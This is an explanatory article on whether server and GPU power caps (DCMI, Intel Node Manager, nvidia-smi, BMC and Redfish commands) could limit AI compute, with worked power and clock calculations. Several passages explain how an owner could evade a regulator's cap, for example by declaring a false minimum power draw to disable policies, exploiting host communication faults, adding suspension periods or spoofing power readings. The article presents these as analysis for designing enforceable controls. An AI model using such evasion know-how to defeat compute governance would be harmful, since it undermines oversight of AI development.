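# Power caps on servers and GPUs as a limit on AI compute

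## What a power cap is and why it might limit AI compute

A power cap, or power limit, is the maximum power in watts that a device or system may draw, usually averaged over a short time. Modern servers and their processors contain circuits and firmware (the low-level software that comes with a device) that enforce the cap by slowing the machine down. Data-center operators use power caps to keep electrical circuits from overloading, fit more machines on one power feed, and save energy. Slowing a machine also slows its computation, so power caps could in principle also limit how much computation a company or country can put into artificial intelligence.

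### From the grid connection to the chip

Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, which are chips designed to do many multiplications and additions in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Others include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

Many AI servers have eight GPUs, each with its own fast memory. They also have one or two central processors (CPUs), which have separate memory, run the operating system and send work to the GPUs. Network cards let thousands of GPUs in different servers work on one model, and power supplies convert the incoming current. A baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board, monitors and controls the server even when its operating system is off. Operators stack servers and network switches in racks, which are cabinets about the size of a fridge. In many newer designs, the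 rack also holds a power shelf that converts incoming power to direct current for all its servers. The largest installations contain more than 100,000 AI chips and draw as much power as a medium-sized city, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of over 500 such systems.

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage. Transformers step it down, switchgear divides it among circuits with breakers, and battery-backed supplies cover short interruptions. Cables or metal bars then carry it to the racks, where a power shelf or the servers' own supplies convert alternating current to direct current. Regulators next to each GPU lower the voltage to roughly one volt. Every stage has a maximum load and turns some of the power into heat. An engineer can measure or limit power at many of these points. A limit at the site entrance applies to everything the site draws, including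 these losses, while a limit on one chip applies only to that chip.

The difference depends on how much of the site's power the chips receive. A chip's power is usually given as its rated power, or thermal design power (TDP), which is the sustained power that its designers expect it to draw, and its cooling to remove, at the default setting. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, lists 400 watts for Nvidia's A100 and 700 for its successor, the H100. Eight H100s are therefore rated at 5.6 kilowatts in total, excluding the CPUs, memory and fans. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a round figure of 1,000 watts for current chips at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of shipments, puts the whole site's draw at roughly twice the combined rated power of its chips. In a separate calculation, Epoch AI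 multiplies by 2.5. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, likewise puts the chips' share at less than half and attributes much of the remainder to cooling.

With the factor of 2.5, a site that draws 100 megawatts supplies 40 of them to its chips. A cap that cuts every chip's draw by 40% then reduces the site's load by 16 megawatts, plus any savings on cooling. The electricity bill therefore falls by a smaller percentage than the chips' power draw.

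### Watts, joules, FLOP/s and FLOP

Power, in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy. Energy, in joules, is power added up over time, so one watt for one second is one joule. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during its training, according to earlier work cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). That is an average power of 150 kilowatts.

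Computation also has a rate and a total. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. The amount of work in a job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). According to Ostrovsky, recent frontier models, the most capable of their time, take around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train.

A power cap acts only on the first of these quantities. Suppose a GPU rated at 700 watts draws all of that power while sustaining 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and needs ten hours for a job. Its operator then caps it at 420 watts, and the chip loses a fifth of its speed. That last figure is invented, but over part of its power range a chip normally loses a smaller share of its speed than of its power, because it can lower its voltage along with its clock.

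| | No cap | Cap at 420 W |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 700 W | 420 W |
| Rate of computation | 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s | 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s |
| Time to finish | 10 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Energy | 7 kWh (25.2 million joules) | 5.25 kWh (18.9 million joules) |
| Total computation | 1.44 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | 1.44 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP |

Power fell by 40%, speed by 20% and energy by 25%. The total computation did not change at all; the job just finished later. In symbols, the total is

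$$C = n \cdot r(P) \cdot t$$

where *n* is the number of chips, *r(P)* the rate that one chip reaches at power *P*, and *t* the running time. The cap fixes an upper bound on *P* and leaves the owner free to raise *n* or *t*. Five of the capped GPUs do as much work per second as four uncapped ones, and they draw 2,100 watts between them where the four draw 2,800. An owner with chips to spare could obey a cap on each chip, use less electricity than before and lose no speed.

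Training a frontier model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 such GPUs would take 29 days without the cap and 36 days with it. Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. A permanent cap on all their hardware would slow the experiments too, so companies could do less research in a year unless they made up the difference with more chips. The cap has no effect on a chip that already draws less power than the cap allows, perhaps because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

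### Capping, metering and switching off

A power cap works as a feedback loop. A sensor measures the power, and a controller compares the recent average with the limit. The controller lowers the chip's speed when the average is too high and lets it rise again when the average falls below the limit. Metering uses only the sensor, so it can show that a site drew more power than its owner declared, but the machines keep running at full speed until somebody acts on the reading.

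Operators already meter power for whole facilities, and Ansari rates this as usable today for coarse detection of large-scale AI training. But a climate simulation or a financial model can produce much the same power demand, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes adding tamper-detecting meters to existing hardware to report each chip's energy use to a remote party. Even these meters could not show what the chip was computing. A power cap can't distinguish AI training from other workloads either, so it would directly slow the climate simulation as well.

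Switching servers off is a blunter way to limit compute than capping their power. A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can shut it down, and a breaker can cut off a whole row of racks. Computation then stops, and a training run loses whatever it has done since it last saved its state. A capped machine keeps working at a chosen fraction of its speed, which is easier to tolerate for months. This is arguably the main attraction of caps as a policy instrument, because hospitals, banks and ordinary users of AI services on the same hardware would get slower service rather than none.

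An administrator can set a cap by two routes. In-band control goes through the server's own operating system, where the administrator logs in and runs a program that passes the new limit to the hardware. Out-of-band control uses a separate path, usually a management network connected to the BMC, so it does not depend on the operating system and works even when that system is not running. The BMC accepts commands through standard management protocols, the older IPMI and the newer Redfish. On a rented server, the customer may have full control of the operating system while the cloud company keeps control of the management network, which lets the company set a limit that the customer cannot lift. A firm that owns and runs its own servers controls both routes.

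### Why compute, and why hardware that already exists

"Compute" means computing power as an input to AI. Governments and researchers treat it as a point of control largely because the other inputs are so hard to restrict. Data and algorithms can cross a border in seconds, whereas accelerators are physical objects that an authority can count, withhold or inspect. This contrast is central to the case made in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that frontier AI requires compute, that large installations are easy to detect, that their capacity is measurable, and that a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Lawmakers have followed this reasoning. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training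 took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. These thresholds apply to the total computation used to train a model, which the power cap in the table did not change. They also rely on developers' own figures, and Ansari notes that neither jurisdiction set up an independent technical way to check them. Controlling compute also has limits because better algorithms get more capability out of each FLOP, and developers can spread a training run over several sites or rent machines in a country with laxer rules.

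Many proposals for checking AI compute rely on new chips that count their own operations or refuse to run without a licence. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and that it would take four more years for enough of them to be in use. Expert opinions collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board on hardware that could satisfy rival states range from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. These obstacles explain the interest in retrofits, which are controls added to hardware already built or installed, through configuration, firmware or extra equipment. O'Gara and colleagues note that some hardware-based mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers. A power cap may need even less, because the control is already in the machine and someone only has to change a number.

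Such a retrofit would have to cover a large number of chips. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips estimates that the five biggest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, about half of them from Nvidia. The estimate is based mostly on revenues and prices, but the Nvidia part has firmer support because Epoch AI checks it against the company's own disclosure of 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs (its two latest generations at the time) shipped through October 2025. The total leaves out smaller designers and includes both retired chips and chips that had shipped but were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) accounts for the delay between shipping and operation. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could perform as many operations per second. Sales in this unit also came to about 20 million,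 by coincidence, and perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute capacity at the end of 2025, according to another Epoch AI estimate. Of all the AI compute sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A handful of companies in one country could therefore cap most of the world's AI hardware if they chose to or had to. The rest would still be millions of chips with many owners.

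Epoch AI reports that the AI computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at that pace, everything shipped by the end of 2025 will make up 40% of the world's capacity a year later and 16% after two years. A one-off retrofit of today's machines would therefore soon cover only a small share of the total. But newer chips will mostly lack governance features too while designs that include them remain in development, and a retrofit that uses ordinary power settings could be extended to each new generation.

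Whether power caps could slow AI development depends partly on how much they slow real training and use of models; the example above uses an assumed loss of one fifth. It also depends on how well power use indicates the amount of computation, since newer chips do more work per watt and owners can add chips or run them longer. Finally, it depends on who controls the setting. A cap that the owner can lift with one command won't restrain an unwilling owner. That would require an enforced cap, which the owner cannot lift alone, or cannot lift without being detected.

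## Server-level caps: DCMI and Intel Node Manager

Servers have accepted power limits over a network since at least 2010. An administrator sends a limit in watts to the server's BMC, and firmware then tries to keep the whole server's power draw below it. The Data Center Manageability Interface (DCMI) is a standard set of commands for doing this. Intel Node Manager is firmware that carries out such commands on many Intel servers and adds more elaborate rules. Engineers designed both for machines whose CPUs used a large share of the power, but CPUs use only a small share in a server full of GPUs.

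### The Set Power Limit command

DCMI extends IPMI, the older management protocol. It has commands that read the server's power, read the current limit, set a new limit and switch the limit on or off. Intel's *Data Center Manageability Interface Specification Addenda, Errata, and Clarifications* (2010) corrects version 1.1 of the standard and lists the contents of the Set Power Limit command byte by byte. The administrator chooses four values. Lenovo's *Managing the server power using DCMI commands*, a page from a server manual, gives a sample command that contains these:

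| Setting | Size | Bytes in Lenovo's sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception action | 1 byte | 00 | No action |
| Power limit | 2 bytes | A0 00 | 160 watts |
| Correction time | 4 bytes | E8 03 00 00 | 1,000 milliseconds |
| Sampling period | 2 bytes | E8 03 | 1,000 seconds |

The low byte comes first, so E8 03 is the hexadecimal number 03E8, or 1,000.

The power limit covers the whole server. The two-byte field for the limit can hold any number up to 65,535, though the firmware may reject a value outside its supported range. In the power reading that Lenovo prints alongside the command, the server draws 57 watts, so a limit of 160 watts would not have slowed it.

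The correction time is how long the power may stay above the limit before the BMC takes the exception action. The clock restarts whenever the power falls to or below the limit. For example, a server with a correction time of ten seconds might have its power dip briefly below the limit every eight seconds. If the controller detects the dips, the BMC never takes the exception action, however far above the limit the server runs in between.

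The exception action can be nothing, an entry in the system event log, or a hard power-off and a log entry. A hard power-off cuts power without giving the operating system time to save anything. DCMI also leaves some values for actions that manufacturers define. The sampling period only sets the window over which the controller calculates power statistics and does not affect how it controls power.

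Setting the limit does not necessarily activate it. The administrator activates it with a separate command and deactivates it by sending the same command with a different value. If a limit is already active, a new number may take effect immediately, but Intel advises software to send the activation command every time. The setting should also survive a loss of power.

The errata compare the limit to a "circuit breaker" that protects a data center's power supply from servers with abnormal, prolonged surges. They also call it a static ceiling and tell programmers not to use the command for limits that change often. The definition covers what happens when a server stays over the limit, but it leaves each manufacturer to decide how the server should reduce its power. A server that only logged the event when it exceeded its limit could arguably still comply.

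Some firmware does more. openUBMC's *Set Power Limit* (2025), part of the documentation for a Chinese open-source BMC firmware, describes a controller that tries to bring the power below the limit within the correction time and takes the exception action only if this fails. The command has the same fields as in DCMI, plus an action that restarts the server. But the documentation's example sets a limit of 900 watts with no action on failure, so a server that could not get down to 900 watts would keep running above it.

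Support for the exception actions also varies. Lenovo warns that some of its servers may not support them and gives the hard power-off as an example. DCMI has a command that lists a server's capabilities, but its reply has a single bit for power management, which Intel defines as either monitoring alone or monitoring with limiting. An inspector who used that bit to count the servers that can hold a cap would include machines that can only measure their power.

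Sending the command to many servers is easy. Ubuntu Manpages' *ipmi-dcmi* documents a free command-line tool that accepts a list or range of server names and contacts 64 at a time by default. A company with 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server, could reach all 12,500 servers in about 200 batches. The tool also has an in-band mode for the machine it runs on.

### OpenBMC and Redfish

OpenBMC is open-source BMC firmware that several manufacturers adapt for their servers. Tran's OpenBMC code change, *dcmi*, connects DCMI's correction time, sampling period and exception action to the firmware's internal power-cap settings. Tran tested it by setting the values with a DCMI tool and reading them back. This confirms that the firmware stores the values correctly, but another part of the firmware has to act on them, and the test did not show whether any server's power fell.

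Redfish, the newer standard, sends management commands as web requests with named fields instead of numbered bytes. Its original format for power control has fields for a limit in watts, a correction time in milliseconds and an exception action, so it can express nearly the same command as DCMI. Intel (2024) publishes a Redfish specification for the OpenBMC firmware on its Xeon Scalable servers. An authority that wanted to cap a mixed fleet could therefore write one instruction and translate it into either format, but it would still have to learn from each manufacturer how the server responds.

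### How a Node Manager policy works

Intel built Node Manager to cap power on its own platforms. Version 3.0 (Intel, 2015) runs on the Management Engine, a small controller inside the server's chipset, separate from the CPUs. The Management Engine has no external connection for these commands, so the administrator's console sends a policy to the BMC over the management network, and the BMC relays it over an internal bus. Node Manager stores the policy, reads the server's power from the power supplies or the BMC, and slows the processors when the power is too high.

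Each policy applies to one part of the server, called a domain: the entire platform, the CPUs, the memory, or "high-power I/O". For the entire platform, the administrator can limit either the power entering the power supplies or the direct current leaving them. The high-power I/O domain is the closest to a cap on accelerators. But Node Manager reads the domain's range of possible limits from Intel's discontinued Xeon Phi accelerator cards, so an administrator could not count on it to control an Nvidia GPU.

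Node Manager also creates a hardware-protection policy. Administrators can read this policy but cannot modify or remove it, and it stays active even when they switch off all the others. Shipped firmware has therefore already included a power cap that the owner could not delete through the normal commands. On modular systems, however, a different command can change the policy's wattage limit.

A policy may have a trigger, a condition that must hold before the limit applies. Without one, Node Manager enforces the limit all the time. A temperature trigger starts the policy when the air entering the server is hotter than a chosen value. Another trigger starts it if the BMC fails to send an expected message within a set time after the server restarts.

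A boot-time policy sets the server to start in a low-power mode and can disable a chosen number of cores on each CPU. The startup firmware should lock that number so that the operating system cannot turn the cores back on. This restriction is firmer than a limit in watts, but it applies only to CPUs.

Suppose an administrator sets a whole-platform limit of 800 watts, with a correction time of ten seconds and shutdown as the exception action. The server's power then jumps from 700 to 900 watts. Node Manager averages the power over half the correction time, here five seconds, to decide when the limit has been exceeded. The average reaches 800 watts after 2.5 seconds, and the ten-second correction time starts. If throttling has not brought the average back below the limit when that time ends, the BMC turns the server off. Intel warns that the shutdown can come as late as 1.5 times the correction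 time after the power first crossed the limit, or 15 seconds here.

Node Manager can slow a CPU in two ways, through P-states and T-states. P-states are preset combinations of frequency and voltage, and a slower P-state reduces both. T-states reduce the duty cycle, so the processor works only part of the time. They don't lower the voltage, so they give up more speed for each watt saved. Node Manager can also throttle memory.

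By default, Node Manager uses T-states and memory throttling only if the policy's exception actions include shutdown. An administrator can override this to forbid them, or to force their use when the limit must always hold. Node Manager turns a DCMI limit into an ordinary platform-wide policy with this default setting, so the exception action in a DCMI command probably also affects how hard the server throttles. T-states would be allowed if that action is a hard power-off, but not if it only writes to the log.

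Part of this mechanism depends on the operating system, because Node Manager requests P-state and T-state changes from the operating system's power management. A communication problem between Node Manager and the host suspends the policy. An operator using the cap to protect its own circuits would want to repair such a fault, but a server owner might be able to exploit it to evade a regulator's cap, because the owner chooses the operating system. Node Manager keeps statistics on requests that the operating system did not handle properly, which might reveal such evasion, but they disappear when the Management Engine restarts, and an administrator can reset them with a command.

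A policy can also include up to five suspension periods that turn off enforcement. These are set in six-minute steps and repeat on chosen days of the week. An authority could use them to cap a data center only during the hours when the electricity grid is short of power. To enforce a permanent limit on AI, the authority would need to check that nobody had added any suspension periods.

### Zero watts, missing readings and reserved policies

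A few features of Node Manager resemble what an outside authority would want from a cap, although Intel built them for ordinary operations.

An administrator can set the limit to zero watts, which Node Manager treats as a special instruction to throttle as far as it can, whatever the current power. It sends no alert about the limit and does not shut the server down, even if the policy lists shutdown as its exception action. The firmware accepts zero even where the lowest ordinary limit is higher. This would be convenient in an emergency, because the same command works on every server and nobody has to work out a cap for each model that is low enough to be effective without turning machines off. But the throttling comes from P-states and, if the policy permits them, T-states, so it slows the CPUs and doesn't directly slow the GPUs.

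Another policy takes effect when power readings go missing. The administrator chooses a timeout, in tenths of a second, and a throttling level from 0 to 100%. If Node Manager receives no readings for that long, it throttles the server to the chosen level and may use T-states to do so. An owner therefore can't defeat a cap simply by disconnecting the sensor, because that would slow the server. But a power supply or BMC that falsely reported 600 watts while the server drew 900 would not trigger this policy, because readings would still be arriving.

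Node Manager can also reserve a policy for the party that created it. Every IPMI message contains a logical unit number (LUN) from 0 to 3, and Node Manager stores this number with each new policy. If a later request to change or remove the policy has a different LUN, Node Manager rejects it. Remote consoles use LUN 0, and the BMC can use another for its own policies. In Intel's example, this stops a user from accidentally disabling a policy that the BMC has set.

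This reservation protects against accidents but offers little protection against a determined owner, because a LUN is a two-bit address and isn't secret. Node Manager also accepts a command from any LUN to disable all policies, or all policies in one domain. The command that declares the server's minimum power draw works from any LUN too, and Node Manager disables every policy whose limit is below that minimum. An owner could remove an 800-watt cap by declaring that the server never draws less than 900 watts, and the cap would stay off until somebody set the policy again. A reservation that could bind an unwilling owner would need cryptographic proof of who sent each command, and it would have to cover the commands that disable policies indirectly.

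### Node Manager on current servers

Intel appears to be phasing out Node Manager, though the evidence is incomplete. Intel (2013) specified version 2.0 for several generations of chipset, and the 2015 specification covers the C610 chipset. Intel's *ReleaseNotesBMC 1.81* shows that the feature lasted much longer. It lists a bug on the Node Manager settings page in a firmware build labelled "egs", which apparently refers to Eagle Stream, the server platform Intel launched in 2023. Many servers with H100 GPUs use CPUs from that platform.

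Intel's support staff have since described Node Manager as deprecated and discontinued. They were replying to trympet, a user of Intel's community forum who wanted test data from a server with Node Manager 2.0 or later, and they pointed to Intel's other server-management tools. A forum reply is weak evidence about a whole product line, and this one gives no date after which new servers lack the feature.

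The design of newer servers is a stronger reason to think that Node Manager has at least changed. ServeTheHome's *Supermicro SYS-112C-TN Review 1P Intel Xeon 6 1U Server* reports that Intel's Xeon 6 platforms no longer have a separate chipset, because its functions have moved into the CPU. The 2015 specification puts the Management Engine, and therefore Node Manager, in that chipset, so a Xeon 6 server can't run Node Manager the same way. Its replacement most likely runs on the BMC, since the BMC already receives the commands and can read the power supplies, but it is unclear whether the special policies described above survived. Servers with AMD processors never had Node Manager.

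A policy on AI hardware should therefore not assume that these features exist. A plain limit in watts, sent through DCMI or Redfish, is more widely available.

### The power budget of an eight-GPU server

We can estimate how much a server-level limit can slow AI work by using the example of a server whose eight H100s can draw a total of 5.6 kilowatts. We assume that the whole server draws 10 kilowatts at full load and that its two CPUs draw 350 watts each, or 0.7 kilowatts together. The remaining 3.7 kilowatts go to memory, fans, network cards, storage and losses in the power supplies. Our figures for the CPUs and the whole server are round numbers, but they would have to be far off to change the result.

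Now an administrator sets a limit of 8 kilowatts, a cut of 20%.

| Response of the firmware | Power of the server | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the power of the CPUs | 9.65 kW | 1.65 kW over the limit |
| Removes all CPU power (impossible in a working server) | 9.3 kW | 1.3 kW over the limit |
| Lowers each GPU from 700 to 450 W | 8 kW | Meets the limit |
| Turns the server off | Almost zero | All work stops |

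Throttling the CPUs alone can't bring power close to the target. Halving their power saves only 3.5% of the total, so the lowest limit this method could hold is about 9.65 kilowatts. Memory throttling would save a little more, and the fans might slow slightly. The GPUs could still draw their full 5.6 kilowatts.

CPU throttling could still slow AI work indirectly. The CPUs prepare data and send instructions to the GPUs, and a GPU that has to wait does less work and draws less power. Training on data prepared in advance might hardly slow down, while a job that needs a lot of CPU work could slow down badly. An owner could also reduce the effect by preparing more of the data on other machines. CPU throttling is therefore a poor way to reduce computing speed by a chosen amount.

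If the firmware can throttle only CPUs and memory, the effect of the 8-kilowatt limit depends on the exception action. If the action is set to none or to logging, the server keeps working at close to full speed, and logging only adds a record. If it is set to a hard power-off, the server shuts down once the correction time has passed. A large training run spreads each step of the calculation across all its servers and usually has to stop when one of them fails, so a limit meant to slow the run by a fifth could instead halt it repeatedly.

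The slowdown will be moderate and predictable only if the BMC passes part of the limit on to the GPUs, which in this example means capping each one at 450 watts. The BMC can do this only if the manufacturer has provided a connection to the GPUs and firmware that uses it.

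## GPU power limits and how the chip obeys them

A GPU enforces a power limit with its own sensors and firmware. The operating system or the BMC sends the limit in watts, and the card continually adjusts its speed to stay within it. This limit acts directly on the chips that do the arithmetic, whereas a server-level cap may throttle little besides the CPUs. However, each card's firmware rejects any limit below a certain minimum, called the cap floor.

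### The control loop

Suppose a program on a GPU with a 350-watt limit moves from fetching data to multiplying large matrices. More of the chip's circuits now switch at once, so the chip draws more current. A sensor at the voltage regulator measures the current, and a controller multiplies it by the voltage to get the power, which is now 420 watts. Because this is over the limit, the controller lowers the voltage. The clock has to slow down too, because transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage and would make errors at the old speed. The controller repeats the correction until the power is back at the limit.

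Straube, Lowe-Power and colleagues, in *Improving Provisioned Power Efficiency in HPC Systems with GPU-CAPP*, describe this sequence for a research design tested in simulation. Their controller sets each new voltage from the current error and the accumulated error. It runs once every microsecond, and the power exceeds the target for less than 20 microseconds at a time. They put the loop in hardware because a GPU's power changes quickly, and they considered software control, which takes about 100 microseconds to react, too slow for the peaks. On the older Nvidia card they simulated, one program's peak power was almost four times its average.

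Nvidia's cards work in broadly the same way, but the company publishes less about how they do it. According to the manual for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line management tool, a card stays within its power limit by changing its performance state, a level from P0 (fastest) to P12 (slowest). The power reading covers the entire board, so the limit applies to the memory as well as the processor.

In *Towards Improved Power Management in Cloud GPUs*, Patel, Gong and colleagues measured how GPUs respond to a power cap because they found the behaviour poorly documented. They ran 38 programs on three Nvidia cards: the A100 and two designed mainly for graphics, the RTX A5000 and RTX 6000. A power cap slowed the arithmetic units but had little effect on memory speed. On the A5000, the memory clock never fell more than 5% below its maximum, even when the arithmetic clock had dropped to its minimum.

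The cards also exceeded their power caps in three ways. Some programs briefly drew up to 38% more than the cap, usually at the start of an intensive phase. WideResNet, an image-recognition model, repeatedly spiked up to 15% over the cap. A program that multiplies sparse matrices drew a steady 120 watts despite a 100-watt cap, because it used the memory heavily and the card did not slow the memory down. Its power draw stayed within the cap once the researchers lowered the memory clock themselves.

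An operator who uses caps to protect a circuit has to leave spare capacity for power spikes. The spikes matter much less to an authority that wants to limit computation, since the amount of work a GPU does depends on its average power over hours or days. Steady violations are more concerning, because a card can accept a low limit and then fail to meet it. An authority that sets very low caps should therefore check the power readings as well as the setting.

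### Frequency, voltage and power

Engineers call the joint lowering of clock and voltage dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS). It saves much more power than slowing the clock alone. Every time a circuit switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the energy this takes grows with the square of the voltage. The clock determines how often it happens. The power of the whole card is then roughly

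$$P = P_0 + c\,V^2 f$$

where *f* is the clock frequency, *V* the supply voltage and *c* the capacitance that the program switches in an average clock cycle. *P*<sub>0</sub> is a constant part that the card draws whatever its clock, for example through current that leaks across transistors. In a real chip this part also shrinks a little when the voltage falls, so the formula is a simplification.

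If the voltage falls in step with the frequency, the second term depends on the cube of the clock. The following GPU is an illustration and does not represent any product. It draws 700 watts at full clock, of which 100 are constant and 600 are dynamic. At a fraction *x* of its full clock, it draws

$$P = 100 + 600x^3$$

If a GPU draws 700 watts at full clock speed, with 100 watts of static power and 600 watts of dynamic power that scales with the cube of clock speed, a 350-watt cap leaves 250 watts for dynamic power. The fraction of full clock speed it can sustain, *x*, is then given by *x*<sup>3</sup> = 250/600, so *x* is about 0.75. Halving the power therefore reduces clock speed by only about a quarter. A 200-watt cap leaves 100 watts for dynamic power, which reduces *x* to about 0.55.

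But the voltage can't fall indefinitely, because transistors stop working reliably below a certain level. Suppose this GPU reaches its minimum voltage at 70% of full clock, where it draws 306 watts. Below that point only the clock can fall, and the power is

$$P = 100 + 600 \times 0.7^2 \times x = 100 + 294x$$

The 200-watt cap now leaves about 34% of the clock instead of 55%.

| Power cap | Clock if the voltage keeps falling | Clock if the voltage stops falling at 70% |
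|---|---|---|
| 700 W | 100% | 100% |
| 500 W | 87% | 87% |
| 350 W | 75% | 75% |
| 200 W | 55% | 34% |
| 150 W | 44% | 17% |

A mild power cap slows computation only a little. Cutting 200 watts from the uncapped GPU lowers its clock speed by 13%, while cutting another 150 watts once it is capped at 350 watts lowers it by a further 20 to 41 percentage points. Halving this GPU's speed requires cutting its power by about two-thirds.

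In *Energy and Power Efficiency for Applications on the Latest NVIDIA Technology*, Gray (2024) lowered an H100's clock from 1,980 to 1,200 megahertz, or 61% of its maximum, during a molecular simulation, and the GPU used 68% as much energy for the same work. If speed is proportional to clock, our illustrative GPU would use 66% as much energy with the minimum voltage and 55% without it. This suggests that the column with the minimum voltage is more realistic, although a larger constant part would also raise the figure.

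The formula also shows why the same cap slows some programs more than others, so an authority that sets a cap in watts only partly determines the resulting speed. A program that spends much of its time waiting for memory might switch only half as much capacitance per cycle. On the same GPU, it would draw 400 watts at full clock, and a 350-watt cap would slow it to 94% of full clock instead of 75%. Gray found that both the H100's power draw and how steeply it fell as the clock slowed depended on the application.

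### Setting the limit from the operating system

On a server with Nvidia GPUs, an administrator can set the limit in-band with nvidia-smi. The command `nvidia-smi -i 0 -pl 450` caps the first GPU at 450 watts. The tool uses NVML, a software library that other programs can also call directly and that takes the limit in milliwatts. According to *Device Commands*, Nvidia's documentation for this part of the library, every such change requires administrator rights.

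The power limit must be between a minimum and a maximum that the card reports. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum titled *nvidia-smi -i 0 -pl 80*, a user tried to set an 80-watt limit, but nvidia-smi rejected it and gave the valid range as 100 to 250 watts.

On Nvidia modules that combine a GPU with a CPU, the administrator has to choose whether the power limit covers the GPU alone or the whole module. A limit on the GPU alone works as described above. A limit on the whole module lets the GPU draw more power when the CPU needs less. Nvidia's manual also describes a separate setting, GPU base power, for the most that the GPU may draw without taking power from another component. A cap on AI computation should probably cover the GPU itself, because under a module limit the GPU could draw most of the module's power when a program hardly uses the CPU.

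nvidia-smi also shows whether a cap has any effect. It lists the reasons why a card is running below its requested clock, and one of them is the software power cap. A counter adds up the time during which that reason applied. Suppose an inspector finds a 450-watt limit on a GPU and the counter has not moved during a month of heavy use. The limit has then not slowed the GPU.

AMD's ROCm software includes a similar command-line tool, amd-smi, which can read and change the power cap on AMD's accelerators.

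Patel and colleagues explain that cloud companies often hand an entire GPU over to a customer's virtual machine, which gives nearly full performance. The company then needs the customer's help to set the GPU's power limit in-band. Without that help, it can set the limit only out-of-band.

### Setting the limit through the BMC

Out-of-band control of GPUs has developed later and less evenly than in-band tools. When Patel and colleagues surveyed it, no standard protocol existed. Nvidia's proprietary protocol, SMBPBI, could set power caps but provided few detailed readings or controls.

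Lenovo's *GPU power capping settings (trained technician only)* explains how to cap the power of the four GPUs in one of its servers. A technician sends the limit to the BMC in an IPMI command, and the BMC passes the same limit to all four GPUs. After 30 to 50 seconds, the technician reads the value back from each one. If a reading is wrong, Lenovo tells the technician to restart the server's power and check again, then to cut off the supply completely if the problem continues. An operator with thousands of these servers would need to automate the check, because some GPUs might not have applied the new limit.

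The command can set the limit to 700 watts (the default), 600 or 500. The eight-GPU server in the previous section needed a cap lower than any of these, 450 watts per GPU, to meet its server-wide limit. The technician may be able to go lower with the in-band tools, because the three levels are specific to Lenovo's BMC and the GPU has its own range of allowed limits.

Lenovo offers these levels so that an enclosure can hold more servers, which lets an owner make up for a cap on each chip by adding chips. The enclosure holds four of the servers at 700 watts per GPU, five at 600 and six at 500. That means 16 GPUs drawing 11.2 kilowatts at the highest level, or 24 drawing 12 kilowatts at the lowest. Our illustrative GPU keeps 87% of its clock speed under a 500-watt cap, so 24 of them would do about as much work as 21 without a cap. The lower limit slows every GPU but raises the computing capacity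 of a full enclosure by about 30%.

*OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* (Blocker, Bodner and colleagues) is version 0.5 of a common standard being developed for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-center hardware. Employees of Nvidia, Microsoft and Google wrote it, so both a leading seller of GPUs and two of the largest buyers took part. The standard is intended to let cloud companies add a new accelerator without writing new management software for it.

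The specification treats plug-in accelerator cards and multi-accelerator boards separately. A plug-in card has its own small management controller, which communicates with the server's BMC through PLDM, a standard protocol for monitoring and controlling components. The card must offer a control that caps its total power if its hardware supports one, while separate caps for each GPU are optional. A board with several accelerators and fast links between them, as in most servers for large-scale training, needs a management controller with a Redfish interface that administrators can reach over a network.

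Two other requirements affect whether a cap would last. The card's controller must support a reset to default settings, and anyone able to send that command could presumably remove a cap. The BMC must also be able to request proof of the accelerator's identity and a signed measurement of its firmware, with no limit on how often. The measurement could reveal that somebody had replaced the firmware with a version that ignores power limits.

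### Several limits at once, and what a reboot does

A GPU can be under more than one power limit. Software may have requested one, the manufacturer builds in others, and the hardware has a maximum. The driver combines them into an enforced limit. For a GPU, Nvidia's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_enforced_power_limit* defines this as the effective limit once the driver has taken all limiters into account. For a module, Nvidia's manual is more explicit and states that the lowest limit applies. ("Enforced" here describes what the driver does. It does not mean that the owner is unable to lift the limit.)

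So if a module has one limit of 900 watts and another of 700, the 700-watt limit applies, and raising the other to 1,000 has no effect. This rule is useful for an outside authority, because the owner could set stricter limits to save energy but could not cancel the authority's limit by setting a looser one. However, it only helps if the authority's limit is stored separately from the owner's. It is unclear whether a BMC command such as Lenovo's creates a separate limit or changes the one that nvidia-smi also controls. If both commands write to the same place, the most recent setting applies.

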